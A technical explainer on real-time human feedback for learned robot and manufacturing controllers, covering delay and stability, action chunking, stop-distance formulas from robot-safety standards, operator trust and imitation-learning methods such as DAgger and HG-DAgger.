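# Real-time human feedback in learned robot and manufacturing control: latency, operator trust and failure modes

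## How people steer a learned controller while it runs

A learned controller is a control system in which at least one part that chooses motions or settings is trained on data. That part, called the policy, turns sensor readings into commands for the machine. People give real-time feedback when they stop the machine, take over its controls, adjust its movements, judge its results or give it a different target while it runs. Most of these inputs affect the machine immediately, and many also become training data for the next version of the policy.

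*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a station on an electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea, where one robot arm pushes three power cables into holes in a circuit board and a second arm solders them. The clearance between cable and hole is 0.3 to 0.6 mm and every cable bends differently, so workers had still done the insertion by hand. Fixed programs handle the predictable motions, and policies trained on less than 20 minutes of data per task handle the rest. A worker comes by every 12 to 15 minutes to load and unload. Suppose instead that an operator stays beside the insertion arm and watches it, with a stop button and a SpaceMouse. The SpaceMouse is a knob that a person pushes and twists to move the arm in three dimensions.

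### The nested loops

Robot builders stack controllers in layers. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates planning, which picks the steps of a task, from action generation, which produces movements, and from actuation-level control, which turns movements into joint positions, speeds or torques. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026) describes the lower part of the stack as a cascade of feedback loops, in which each loop's output is the target for a faster loop beneath it. In the cable arm, the policy takes in camera images and outputs a position slightly ahead of the current one. A joint controller compares that position with the measured one and computes a torque, and a faster loop regulates the motor current to produce that torque. The operator forms a slower loop around all of these, and retraining the policy is usually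 slower still.

| Loop | What it sets | Typical time per cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motor current | Current in the motor | Under 1 ms |
| Joint controller | Torque at each joint | From about 1 ms |
| Policy | Target position, or a short series of them | 20 to 200 ms |
| Operator | Stop, takeover and other inputs | Tenths of a second to seconds |
| Model update | The policy itself | Seconds to days |

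A person reacts far too slowly for the upper rows of the table. Kim and colleagues allow 0.4 seconds for a person to react when ending a recording. In that time, their policy issues eight commands at 20 per second, and a joint controller running at 1,000 cycles per second makes 400 adjustments. At an assumed speed of 10 mm per second, the cable tip travels 4 mm, about ten times the clearance of the hole. The operator can, however, respond to a trend. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot and found that they tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while. The quality of the last command before a takeover hardly distinguished that moment from others.

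The policy also has a timing problem. According to Zhang and Deng, a large model takes 50 to 300 ms per computation, while joint controllers need a new target at least every 20 ms. Designers handle this by having each computation produce an action chunk, a sequence of future commands that typically covers half a second to two seconds. New camera images don't affect a chunk's commands while the arm is executing them. If the cable slips during that time, only the joint controllers respond, by holding the planned positions. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a high command rate can hide this, because 50 commands per second need not mean 50 new decisions per second.

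Lowering the rate of policy decisions can sharply reduce success in tight insertions. *Wrench-ACT*, a 2026 paper on force control, tested this by having an arm insert an industrial connector while changing only that rate. The arm succeeded in 80% of attempts at 50 decisions per second, 36% at 30, 20% at both 15 and 5, and 12% at one. Each of the lower rates had only 25 attempts, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain, but the drop from 80% is too big to be chance. Control theory addresses other effects of delay, which can make a loop oscillate or make the arm travel farther before it stops.

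### How a policy learns

Many robot policies begin with behaviour cloning. A person drives the arm while a computer records the images and commands, and training adjusts the policy until its outputs match the recorded commands. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 cable insertions this way in just over 19 minutes. Errors are known to compound with this method. A small deviation brings the cable to a position that no demonstration covers, where the policy's next command is likely to be worse.

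Reinforcement learning works from outcomes. The machine tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores what happened, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gives the standard formulation, in which the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. A critic is a learned estimate of that sum. For a situation *s* and an action *a* it approximates

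*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …],

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained an arm to insert a memory card, with ten decisions per second and a discount factor of *γ* = 0.97. If success earns a reward of 1, an action that leads to success one second later is worth about 0.74, and one that leads to success five seconds later is worth about 0.22. The critic therefore assigns higher values to faster routes, although the reward depends only on success.

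Trial and error costs material. Kim and colleagues stayed with cloning because exploration at their station repeatedly damaged soldering-iron tips and cable tips.

### Five forms of input

A **stop** halts the arm whatever the policy commands. The operator can press the stop button, or a safety function independent of the policy can trigger a protective stop. At the Pohang station, a laser scanner covers the surroundings, and a neural network separate from the arms' policies checks ten times per second whether anything is in the space around the table. The arms slow to 70% of normal speed when a person enters the outer zone and halt when anything enters the inner one. Kim and colleagues call this monitor a research prototype and do not present it as a certified safety system.

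A stop is of little use for training the later model, because it marks a problem without supplying the right command. Some systems discard even this information. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built that retrains a two-armed robot while it works. The system discards every episode (one attempt at the task) that ends in a stop or a failure and keeps only those that a person has confirmed as successful. The researchers concede that this may bias the data. Any such bias is awkward, because training excludes the attempts that alarmed the operator enough to stop them.

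During a **takeover**, the operator's commands temporarily replace the policy's, while the lower-level control loops keep running. In Luo and colleagues' system, the joint-level controller limits the distance between the target and the arm's measured position, which bounds the contact force whether the target comes from the policy or from the SpaceMouse. Gu and colleagues clear all queued action chunks at each handover so that the arm does not resume a plan made before the operator moved it. On robots with many-jointed hands, a mismatch at handover between the operator's pose and the robot's can make the hand jump, according to work that *ROVE* (2026) reviews.

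Takeovers are useful training data, and designers often give them extra weight. Luo and colleagues store the operator's commands in two data sets and the policy's commands in only one, then draw half of every training batch from each set. When Gu and colleagues' robot inserted a screwdriver bit, people controlled it for 3.69% of the recorded time, yet training balances human-controlled and policy-controlled segments. With equal shares, a moment of human control would count about 26 times as much as a moment of policy control. The extra weight helps when the operator is skilled, but it magnifies a clumsy correction by the same factor. Designers can train the policy to imitate the operator's commands or use them in reinforcement learning. *OHP-RL* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning allows a policy to improve beyond what the operator showed.

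**Added correction.** The policy stays in control, and the operator's input shifts its command, say 2 mm to the left. In *Learning to Absorb Corrections*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) define the executed command as the policy's command plus a scaled correction, cut off at the machine's limits. They took the corrections from scripted reference poses instead of human operators, so they tested only the learning method.

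Engineers then have to decide which policy the human corrections should train. *Res-HIL* (2026) freezes the original policy and uses the corrections to train a second one on top of it. Yuan and colleagues train a second policy and also retrain the original. Measured with the second policy switched off, the original policy's average success rate over five tasks rose from 16% to 76% during training.

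Retraining the original policy can make stored corrections wrong. Suppose the policy commanded 5 mm, the correction added 2 mm and the arm moved 7 mm. If the retrained policy commands 6.5 mm, the old 2 mm correction would push the arm to 8.5 mm. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by storing the total movement of 7 mm and recomputing the correction after each update.

**Rating** a robot's behaviour, for example as good or bad, doesn't change its current movement but can influence its training long afterwards. Luo and colleagues clicked a button on the SpaceMouse when the robot had completed a task, collected roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier then supplied the reward throughout training. For one task, in which the robot whips a block out of a tower, a person instead labelled each attempt when it ended. TAMER, an older method that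 Teegavarapu and colleagues cite, trains a model to predict the rating itself.

A rating arrives after the behaviour it concerns, so someone has to decide which earlier moments it refers to, a problem known as credit assignment. Kim and colleagues apply their 0.4-second allowance by labelling the last eight steps of each demonstration as successful. Both insertion failures in their factory run occurred because the detection logic registered success before the cable was fully seated.

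An operator can **change the setpoint** by giving the controller a different target, such as another hole for the cable or another temperature in a process plant. The policy keeps running and pursues the new target if the target is one of its inputs. In Pohang, the task scheduler specifies the hole, and the policy receives the hole's image coordinates and a small picture of the area around it. Kim and colleagues trained a soldering policy of this type on ten demonstrations at one hole, and it aligned the tool with an unseen hole more closely than the alternatives did. One alternative was a large pretrained model that accepts written instructions. Changing the instruction did not change its behaviour, so an operator could not have steered it that way.

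A setpoint change affects the later model through the data collected at the new target, not as a judgment of the policy. The record has to include the target, because otherwise two nearly identical images may be paired with contradictory commands.

### Updating during operation or between batches

"Real-time feedback" can refer to two arrangements. In both, the operator's input moves the arm immediately, but they differ in when that input changes the policy.

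Kim and colleagues worked in batches. They ran the first version of the policy, recorded corrective demonstrations from the states where it failed, and retrained it. For cable insertion, they added five episodes totaling 16 seconds. Luo and colleagues updated the policy during operation, using a learning process that ran alongside the robot and periodically sent it new parameters. Most tasks took one to two and a half hours to train. Gu and colleagues' system also learns during operation, taking about 0.4 seconds per learning step and producing a new model after every five saved episodes. Their bit-insertion session had 41 saved episodes and took less than an hour, or about one new model every seven minutes. The system uses only imitation learning, so updating during operation does not require reinforcement learning.

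With continuous updates, a bad correction can change the machine's behaviour within minutes, before anyone has tested the result. The operator's experience also goes out of date, because an arm that drifted left all morning may have stopped by noon or started to drift right. Gu and colleagues swap models only between episodes, so each attempt uses a single version of the policy, but this does not check that version. With batches, engineers can test a fixed version before release, but until then the arm repeats a known fault and the operator has to catch it each time.

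Gu and colleagues compared a robot that learned during the session with one that kept a fixed policy while people corrected it and then trained on the stored data. Over 20 unassisted attempts per task, the two completed bit insertion equally often. The robot that learned continuously had one more success on each of two towel tasks and two more at packing a chain, differences small enough to be luck. The advantage of continuous updating is that the robot improves sooner. Based on these results, a factory that can wait until the end of the shift for the improvement has little reason to let a machine change while people work beside it.

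### Trust and reliance

All of these arrangements depend on when the operator chooses to act, which trust alone does not determine. Trust is the operator's belief that the machine will do its task in an uncertain situation. Reliance is whether the operator leaves the machine in control or takes over. An operator who expects the cable to jam may still leave the arm alone because another machine needs attention, and one who fully trusts the arm may take over because a supervisor wants the batch finished by hand.

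At the Pohang station, the operator's reliance on the arms reveals little about trust in them. While the arms worked, the operator had time to run electrical tests on finished motors, and routine inspection found the two failed insertions. Reliance was high because the job was laid out that way. A robot's log records takeovers and stops, which do not establish what the operator believed about the arm. The same problem affects training. Gu and colleagues mention Sirius, a system that weights its data by an approximation of human trust, but any such approximation that uses takeovers measures reliance.

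Trust calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches a system's actual reliability. The Pohang arm succeeded in 322 of 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, so an operator who expected it to fail one time in ten would under-trust it, and one who expected it never to fail would slightly over-trust it. Over-trust can also leave a learning system with few corrections to learn from, because the operator rarely takes over.

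### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can predict how much delay a control loop tolerates before the arm oscillates, or how far the arm moves after a stop command, as long as its assumptions about the arm and the person hold. Robot trials show whether corrections improve a policy on particular tasks. These trials tend to be small, and 20 or 25 attempts are too few to distinguish a controller that fails once in a hundred insertions from one that fails once in a thousand.

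In experiments with operators, researchers can deliberately vary a delay or a machine error and measure its effect on takeovers and stated trust, though a mistake in the laboratory usually has little consequence for the participant. Field reports show whether a system keeps working in production. If the 324 operations in Pohang were independent, two failures are compatible with a long-run failure rate from about 0.1% to 2%. Everyone who wrote the report works for the company that built the system. A five-hour run is also far too short to estimate how often such a machine hurts someone. Researchers can estimate that from injury records if the records identify the type of controller and the total hours such machines have run are known.

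## Theory: what delay does to control and to stopping

A person's correction can be out of date by the time it moves the robot arm. In a loop of repeated corrections, late commands can make the error grow. A stop command is sent only once, so its delay can't cause oscillation, but the machine and anyone near it keep moving until the stop takes effect.

### A worked loop

Suppose the cable arm is 10 mm to the right of its hole, and an operator watching a screen pushes it left at a speed proportional to the visible error. Let *x* be the arm's distance from the hole, *k* the strength of the correction, and *d* the total delay between a position of the arm and the operator's response to it reaching the motors. Then

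*x*′(*t*) = −*k* *x*(*t* − *d*).

With *k* = 4 per second, an error of 10 mm produces a speed of 40 mm per second. Without delay, the arm slows as it nears the hole and never overshoots.

If the operator takes 0.20 s to react and the link (camera, network and display) adds 0.054 s, every command during the first 0.254 s of movement still reflects the original 10 mm error. In that time the arm moves 10.2 mm and reaches the hole, but commands based on its earlier positions keep moving it left, and it overshoots by 5.2 mm before turning back. Each later swing is about half as large as the one before, so the arm settles after a few seconds.

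With a link delay of 0.22 s, the total delay is 0.42 s. The arm travels 16.8 mm before the first updated command arrives, and it turns back 11.8 mm past the hole, farther from the hole than when it started. Each later swing is about 10% larger than the one before. Throughout, the operator pushes in the correct direction for the picture on the screen.

This loop is stable only if *kd* is below π/2, or about 1.57. For *k* = 4 per second, the limit is a delay of 0.39 s. At that limit, the arm swings steadily from side to side, and the delay equals a quarter of a cycle. As the arm passes the hole, the operator is still correcting for where it was a quarter of a cycle earlier, at its farthest point, so the correction is strongest just when none is needed. The arm starts to overshoot at a much shorter delay, when *kd* exceeds about 0.37. For the same *k*, that delay is 0.092 s, less than half the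 assumed reaction time, so the operator would overshoot even if the link added no delay.

### Phase margin and delay margin

To extend this reasoning to loops with more parts, engineers follow a small, regular oscillation once around the loop. The loop's response is meant to oppose the oscillation, but each part adds lag, measured as a fraction of a cycle. If the added lag totals half a cycle, or 180 degrees, the response reinforces the oscillation. If the response is also as large as the original oscillation, the oscillation sustains itself.

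The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the response and the error are equal in size. The **phase margin** is 180 degrees minus the lag at that frequency. A loop with a lag of 135 degrees at crossover has a phase margin of 45 degrees.

A pure delay doesn't change the size of the response. It adds a lag equal to the frequency times the delay, so the longest extra delay that the loop tolerates is

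**delay margin** = phase margin in radians / crossover frequency in radians per second.

In the operator's loop, turning speed into position adds a lag of 90 degrees, and the crossover frequency equals *k*. The delay margin is therefore (π/2)/4, or 0.39 s, as before. A joint controller with a phase margin of 45 degrees and a crossover frequency of 200 radians per second has a delay margin of 4 ms. The faster a loop corrects, the less delay it can tolerate. If a loop has several crossover frequencies, engineers calculate the margin at each and use the smallest.

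The worked loop is a crude model of a person. A real operator can correct more gently after the first overshoot. With the slower link, lowering *k* from 4 to 3 brings *kd* down to 1.26, and the swings die out. Operators can also anticipate where the arm will be, or make one short movement and wait to see the result before making another. Other things the model omits make the task harder. Reaction time varies with attention, the arm has mass, and under added correction the policy may be responding to the same error as the operator. The equation explains why strong corrections and long delays are dangerous together, but only experiments can show at what delay people lose control, or how long the delays on real links are.

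### When the delay varies

People can get used to a constant delay, and software can compensate for one by predicting the arm's movement over a known interval. Neither works when the delay varies. If the video freezes for 0.3 s, the operator keeps correcting an error that may already be gone, and when the picture jumps forward, the operator can't tell whether it is current.

The worked loop is guaranteed to settle, however the delay varies, if *k* times the longest delay stays below 1.5. With *k* = 4, this lowers the permitted delay only slightly, from 0.393 to 0.375 s. The more serious restriction is that the guarantee depends on the longest delay, not the average. A link that usually takes 0.054 s but occasionally takes 0.22 s has a low average delay. With the operator's 0.20 s added, however, the longest delay is 0.42 s, and the guarantee no longer applies. The arm may still settle if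 long delays are rare, but proving this requires knowing how often they occur and whether they cluster.

### Adding pending actions to the state

Delay also undermines a basic assumption of reinforcement learning. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what comes next. With delay, as *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) explains, the next observation also depends on earlier commands whose effects have not yet appeared.

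Suppose the cable arm receives 20 commands per second and its images are 0.2 s old. The latest image shows the cable 3 mm to the left of the hole. Since that image was taken, the policy has issued four commands, for movements of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 mm to the right. The cable is probably only 0.5 mm from the hole, but a policy that uses only the image will treat the distance as 3 mm and overshoot.

The solution is to include the pending actions in the state. If the delay is Δ steps, the policy receives

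*x*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₋Δ, *a*ₜ₋Δ, …, *a*ₜ₋₁),

which consists of the last observed situation *s* and every action *a* chosen since. At each step the oldest action drops off the list and the newest joins it. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces this construction to work from 1987 and 1992 and notes that it covers delays in observing as well as delays in acting.

*Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves that, for delays in acting, a policy produces the same pattern of states and rewards in the enlarged process without delay as in the original process with delay. Standard learning algorithms therefore work without modification, and the enlarged process preserves the optimal solution, according to *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026). "Optimal" here means the best any policy can do with information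 that old. The policy cannot tell from a list of commands whether the cable slipped during the last 0.2 s.

The enlarged state also makes learning harder. If the arm chose among ten movements, four pending commands would multiply the number of possible states by 10,000. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) defines the reward at each step as depending on the oldest pending action, not the one the policy has just chosen. Training therefore has to connect each choice with a reward several steps later, and any delay in a person's rating of the result adds to that gap.

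With a random delay, the list no longer has a fixed length, and the policy needs time stamps to determine which commands an image already reflects. Each delay may be independent, or it may depend on the previous delay or on the robot's situation, for example if a wireless signal weakens whenever the arm moves behind a steel cabinet. A takeover causes a related problem if the system clears the queued commands at the handover, as Gu and colleagues' system does, because a policy that still counted them would estimate the arm's position incorrectly.

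### What action chunks hide

Much of the delay in large policies comes from their own computing time. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) measures this delay in controller steps, as the computing time divided by the length of a step and rounded down. If a robot takes 50 commands per second and the policy needs 100 ms to compute, the delay is five steps. A policy that produced one command at a time would leave the robot without a new command for most of those 100 ms.

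Action chunks solve this supply problem because the robot can carry out the rest of one chunk while the policy computes the next. This is called asynchronous inference. In *SmolVLA* (2025), the robot works through a queue of commands and sends images to a server, which may be remote, and the server returns new chunks. If each chunk arrives before the queue runs out, the arm does not have to pause.

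This does not make the policy's information any newer. Suppose the policy takes a new image every 0.5 s and computes for 0.1 s. If the cable slips just after an image, the next image comes 0.5 s later and new commands are ready 0.1 s after that, so the worst-case reaction time is 0.6 s. The average is 0.35 s. At 10 mm per second, the arm travels 6 mm in the worst case, at least ten times the clearance of the hole. Starting a new computation as soon as the last one ends would cut the worst case to 0.2 s, but the processor would have to run continuously. *FASTER* (2026) distinguishes this reaction time from smoothness, which most earlier work on real-time policies had tried to improve.

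Long chunks are less of a problem when nothing unexpected happens. A chunk that moves the cable to a stationary hole can include the slowdown at the end, so it doesn't overshoot the way the worked loop does.

Delay also complicates the switch from one chunk to the next. With a five-step delay, a chunk planned for steps 0 to 24 runs from step 5 to step 29, when the arm is somewhere else. *VLASH* (2025) addresses this by adding the queued movements to the robot's measured position and planning from the result. Real-time chunking, the method of *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), fixes the commands that will run during the computation and generates the rest of the chunk to fit them. A later variant simulates delays during training, so that the policy learns to continue from commands already under way. Like the enlarged state described above, all three methods use the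 actions that are still pending.

In its developers' tests, real-time chunking increased throughput on every real-robot task and succeeded even at lighting a match. It is harder to say which method is best, because developers tested their methods on different benchmarks and with different underlying policies, as *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out. Rolling the robot's position forward can't predict a slipping cable, because the calculation covers only the robot.

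For the same reason, the queued commands do not include an operator's nudge. If those commands are absolute positions and the correction is added on top, the arm moves back to the old plan as soon as the operator lets go. The operator may conclude that the nudge was too weak and push harder, which is the wrong response in a loop with delay.

### The distance needed for a stop

The current standard for robot cells, ISO 10218-2, is Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025). One of the methods it covers is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track the distance to people and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too short. The standard sets out the required separation in Annex L, which is normative, meaning that anyone who claims to follow this method must apply it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, trace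 the formulas in the annex to an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from that specification:

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

- *S*ₕ is the distance the person can cover before the robot has stopped. It equals the person's speed times the sum of the reaction time and the stopping time.
- *S*ᵣ is the distance the robot covers while the system reacts, which equals the robot's speed times the reaction time.
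- *S*ₛ is the robot's stopping distance once braking begins.
- *C* is the intrusion distance, or how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored space before the sensor registers it.
- *Z*_d and *Z*ᵣ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Strictly, the first two terms are integrals of changing speeds over time. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) lists the conditions under which they reduce to simple products: the robot keeps a constant speed during the reaction time and brakes at a constant rate, and the person's speed changes slowly compared with the robot's.

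In this example, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the standard value when nobody measures the actual speed. The robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 s, and the robot stops within a further 0.3 s and 0.15 m. The table shows the required distance, before the allowances for intrusion and position errors, and how it changes with slower detection or a faster robot with the same brakes.

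| Distance in metres | Example | Detection 0.2 s slower | Robot at 2 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person's movement | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| Robot's movement during reaction | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.92 |

The extra 0.2 s of detection delay adds 0.52 m because the person and the robot are approaching each other at a combined 2.6 m/s. Doubling the robot's speed more than doubles the total. At a constant braking rate, stopping time is proportional to speed and stopping distance is proportional to the square of speed, as in the version of the formula in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022).

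The robot's speed, stopping time and stopping distance have to be consistent with one another. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to a commercial arm moving at 5 m/s, with a stopping time of 0.1 s and a stopping distance of 0.05 m, and gets only 0.236 m before sensor allowances. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 0.25 m, which would raise the total to about 0.44 m.

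The reaction time has to be the longest that can occur. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods…*, measured it for a camera system by flashing a light and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the light flashed just after the camera had captured an image, because most processing steps then ran twice. The Pohang station's monitor has the same weakness because it checks for people only ten times per second. At the speeds in the example, the gap can shrink by 0.26 m between checks. Bricher and Müller measured each algorithm for 300 s, which would probably miss a delay that occurs once a day, and they treated the result as a relative estimate of the maximum.

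The sensor's resolution can matter as much as its speed. ISO 13855, a companion standard on where to place sensors and barriers, has a similar formula with a separate allowance for reaching through the monitored boundary. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, applies the formula to a system that responds in 0.3 s. A sensor that can detect 55 mm objects needs a separation of 0.973 m from the hazard zone. One that detects only objects of 70 mm or more needs 1.450 m, because it may miss an outstretched arm. At walking speed, the extra distance is equivalent to about 0.3 s of delay.

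Engineers can also reverse the separation formula and calculate the highest safe robot speed at a given distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give it as

*v*_max = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*D* − *C*)) − *aT* − *v*ₕ,

where *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *a* the robot's braking rate, *T* the reaction time, *D* the current distance and *C* the smallest distance allowed. With their settings (1.6 m/s, 2.5 m/s², 0.15 s and 0.25 m), the robot may approach at 1.41 m/s when the person is 2 m away and at 0.57 m/s when the person is 1 m away. It must stand still at 0.49 m.

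This caution greatly reduces output. In a 15,000-second simulation with recorded human movements, an arm under the classical limit completed 41 laps of its task. A controller that used the person's measured acceleration and could leave its path completed 994 laps, though it strayed farther from the path than the researchers' preferred method. When their software finds no safe command, it brakes the arm as hard as the motors allow.

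A stop button can't replace automatic detection at these speeds. Kim and colleagues allow 0.4 s for the operator to react. With that delay, the robot in the example travels 0.65 m after the danger appears: 0.4 m before the operator presses the button, 0.1 m while the system reacts and 0.15 m while the robot brakes.

### What a changed policy can break

The separation formula guarantees that the robot will be stationary before it and a person meet, provided that the sensor detects the person in time, the person walks no faster than the assumed speed and the robot stops as measured. The formula doesn't predict how often a sensor will miss someone, and it doesn't cover a person who runs or hardware that has drifted from its measured values. It also assumes that the robot stays still once it has stopped. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a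 self-driving taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian because its perception software misclassified the situation and its planner made it pull over instead of remaining stationary.

A new policy can break the conditions even if the hardware stays the same. Suppose engineers measured the robot in the example at 1 m/s, and a retrained policy accelerates it at 3 m/s² during the 0.1 s reaction time. Braking then starts from 1.3 m/s, and the required distance rises from 0.89 to 1.15 m. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes possible acceleration in its formula for moving hazards, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025), a trade article based on material from the safety-equipment maker Pilz. A new policy may also stretch the arm farther or carry a part differently, and either can change the robot's stopping time.

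For an arm bolted to the floor, engineers can largely prevent this. They can measure stopping at the highest speed, heaviest load and longest reach the robot is allowed, and have a separate safety controller enforce those limits. Retraining then can't invalidate the calculation, because no policy can command anything outside the tested range.

That separation is much harder to achieve with a walking robot, which may fall if its motors lock. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot whose stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. The researchers could base the distance only on the worst stopping time they had measured, and they don't present it as a certified value. Updating the balancing policy would make those measurements obsolete.

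Retraining can also reduce the delay margin. A policy that corrects sideways errors with a strength of 4 per second has a delay margin of 0.39 s, so it is stable with a total delay of 0.25 s. If training on an operator's vigorous corrections raises the strength to 7 per second, the margin falls to 0.22 s and the arm begins to oscillate, although the delay hasn't changed. A speed limit would keep the oscillations from growing indefinitely, but it wouldn't make them die out. A neural network has no single correction strength and may respond more sharply to some images than to others, so a stable test at one hole doesn't establish stability at the next.

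## Theory: how corrections and ratings change a controller

An operator's late input can move the arm at the wrong time, and it can also be attached to the wrong behaviour in the training data. Several learning methods have proofs of how corrections or ratings will change the policy. Each proof makes assumptions about the person, often including how soon they react.

### Why a cloned policy drifts

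Suppose a cloned policy for the cable arm issues a wrong command in one of every 1,000 situations that its demonstrations cover. Errors compound once the cable leaves the demonstrated path, so the total damage can be far greater than those wrong commands would cause on their own.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task and *ε* the probability of a mistake in situations that the demonstrator reaches. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

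*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *T*²*ε*,

where *J* is the expected total cost, *π* the learned policy and *π*\* the demonstrator's. The square appears because the policy has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and after that mistake every remaining step may go wrong too. An insertion that takes 5 s at 20 commands per second has 100 steps. With *ε* = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, as if ten of the hundred steps failed completely. For a task twice as long, it allows 40.

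Some problems reach this worst case, but if the hole had a funnel-shaped rim that guided the cable back, recovering from a mistake would take only a few steps.

More demonstrations don't necessarily improve a cloned policy. When Ross and colleagues cloned a person's steering in a racing game, recording more laps barely changed how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed a recovery. In a second game, the demonstrations came from a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of getting free.

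### DAgger: labels where the policy goes

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects data in the situations that the learned policy actually reaches. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy runs the machine.
2. The expert gives the correct command for every situation that came up.
3. The algorithm adds these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Training produces a new policy from the whole set.

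In early rounds, the expert's commands may also control the machine at some randomly chosen steps. The share of these steps shrinks towards zero as the policy improves.

The bound is now

*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *uTε*_N + a constant.

Here *ε*_N is the error of the best single policy on all the situations visited in *N* rounds. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert controls the machine from then on. To prove the bound, Ross and colleagues replace the expert with the learned policy one step at a time. Each of the *T* replacements adds at most *u* times the probability that the two disagree.

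If the expert can undo any mistake in five steps, and *ε*_N is again 0.001, the extra cost is 0.5 plus the constant for 100 steps and 1 plus the constant for 200. Using the same value for *ε*_N and *ε* makes the contrast with cloning somewhat too favourable, because *ε*_N includes the awkward situations that the policy gets into and will usually be larger than *ε*.

The guarantee requires an expert who labels every situation correctly and can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes. If one wrong command can bend the cable tip so badly that nobody can insert it, the rest of the attempt is ruined. Then *u* grows in proportion to *T*, and the bound is quadratic again.

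The theorem also requires the number of training rounds to grow roughly in proportion to *uT*, and its proof requires a training objective with a single well-defined minimum, which neural networks generally lack. In practice far fewer rounds can be enough. The kart stopped falling off the track after 15. The theorem guarantees only that at least one version of the policy is good, so a factory that always installs the newest version can't rely on it. Engineers still have to compare versions by testing them.

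### HG-DAgger: the person decides when to take over

People find DAgger's labels hard to give. A 5 s insertion needs 100 of them, and the arm may not carry out any of the actions the person specifies. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people steer well only when they can feel the machine respond. If control switches back and forth at random, the machine seems to respond late, and the person begins to overcorrect. In their driving simulation, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time. They suspect the driver's labels had deteriorated but did not measure this directly.

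In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy runs until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over and has sole control until they hand it back. Training uses the original demonstrations and the person's commands during takeovers, and discards everything the policy did by itself.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car driving among simulated obstacles. Its policy had no collisions and never left the road, compared with one collision and one road departure for DAgger and one collision and six departures for behaviour cloning. They caution that the car drove too little to support firm statistical conclusions. More recent work also lets the person decide when to take over. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, combine imitation with reinforcement learning to train mobile robots from takeovers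 as they happen, without a reward or any earlier training.

HG-DAgger gives up the main part of DAgger's guarantee for this convenience. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) prove in *Expert Intervention Learning* that a policy trained on takeovers can copy the expert's recoveries almost as well as possible, yet be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for a takeover.

Their counterexample is a fork where one branch always leads to trouble. On the cable arm, the policy might approach the hole at an angle that bends the cable. Each time, the operator takes over, straightens the cable and finishes the job. A policy trained only on those takeovers can copy the straightening perfectly and still approach at the wrong angle, because the takeovers don't include the approach. Kelly and colleagues' version also keeps the original demonstrations, which may show the right approach. The counterexample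 therefore proves that the guarantee no longer holds, but not that the method usually fails.

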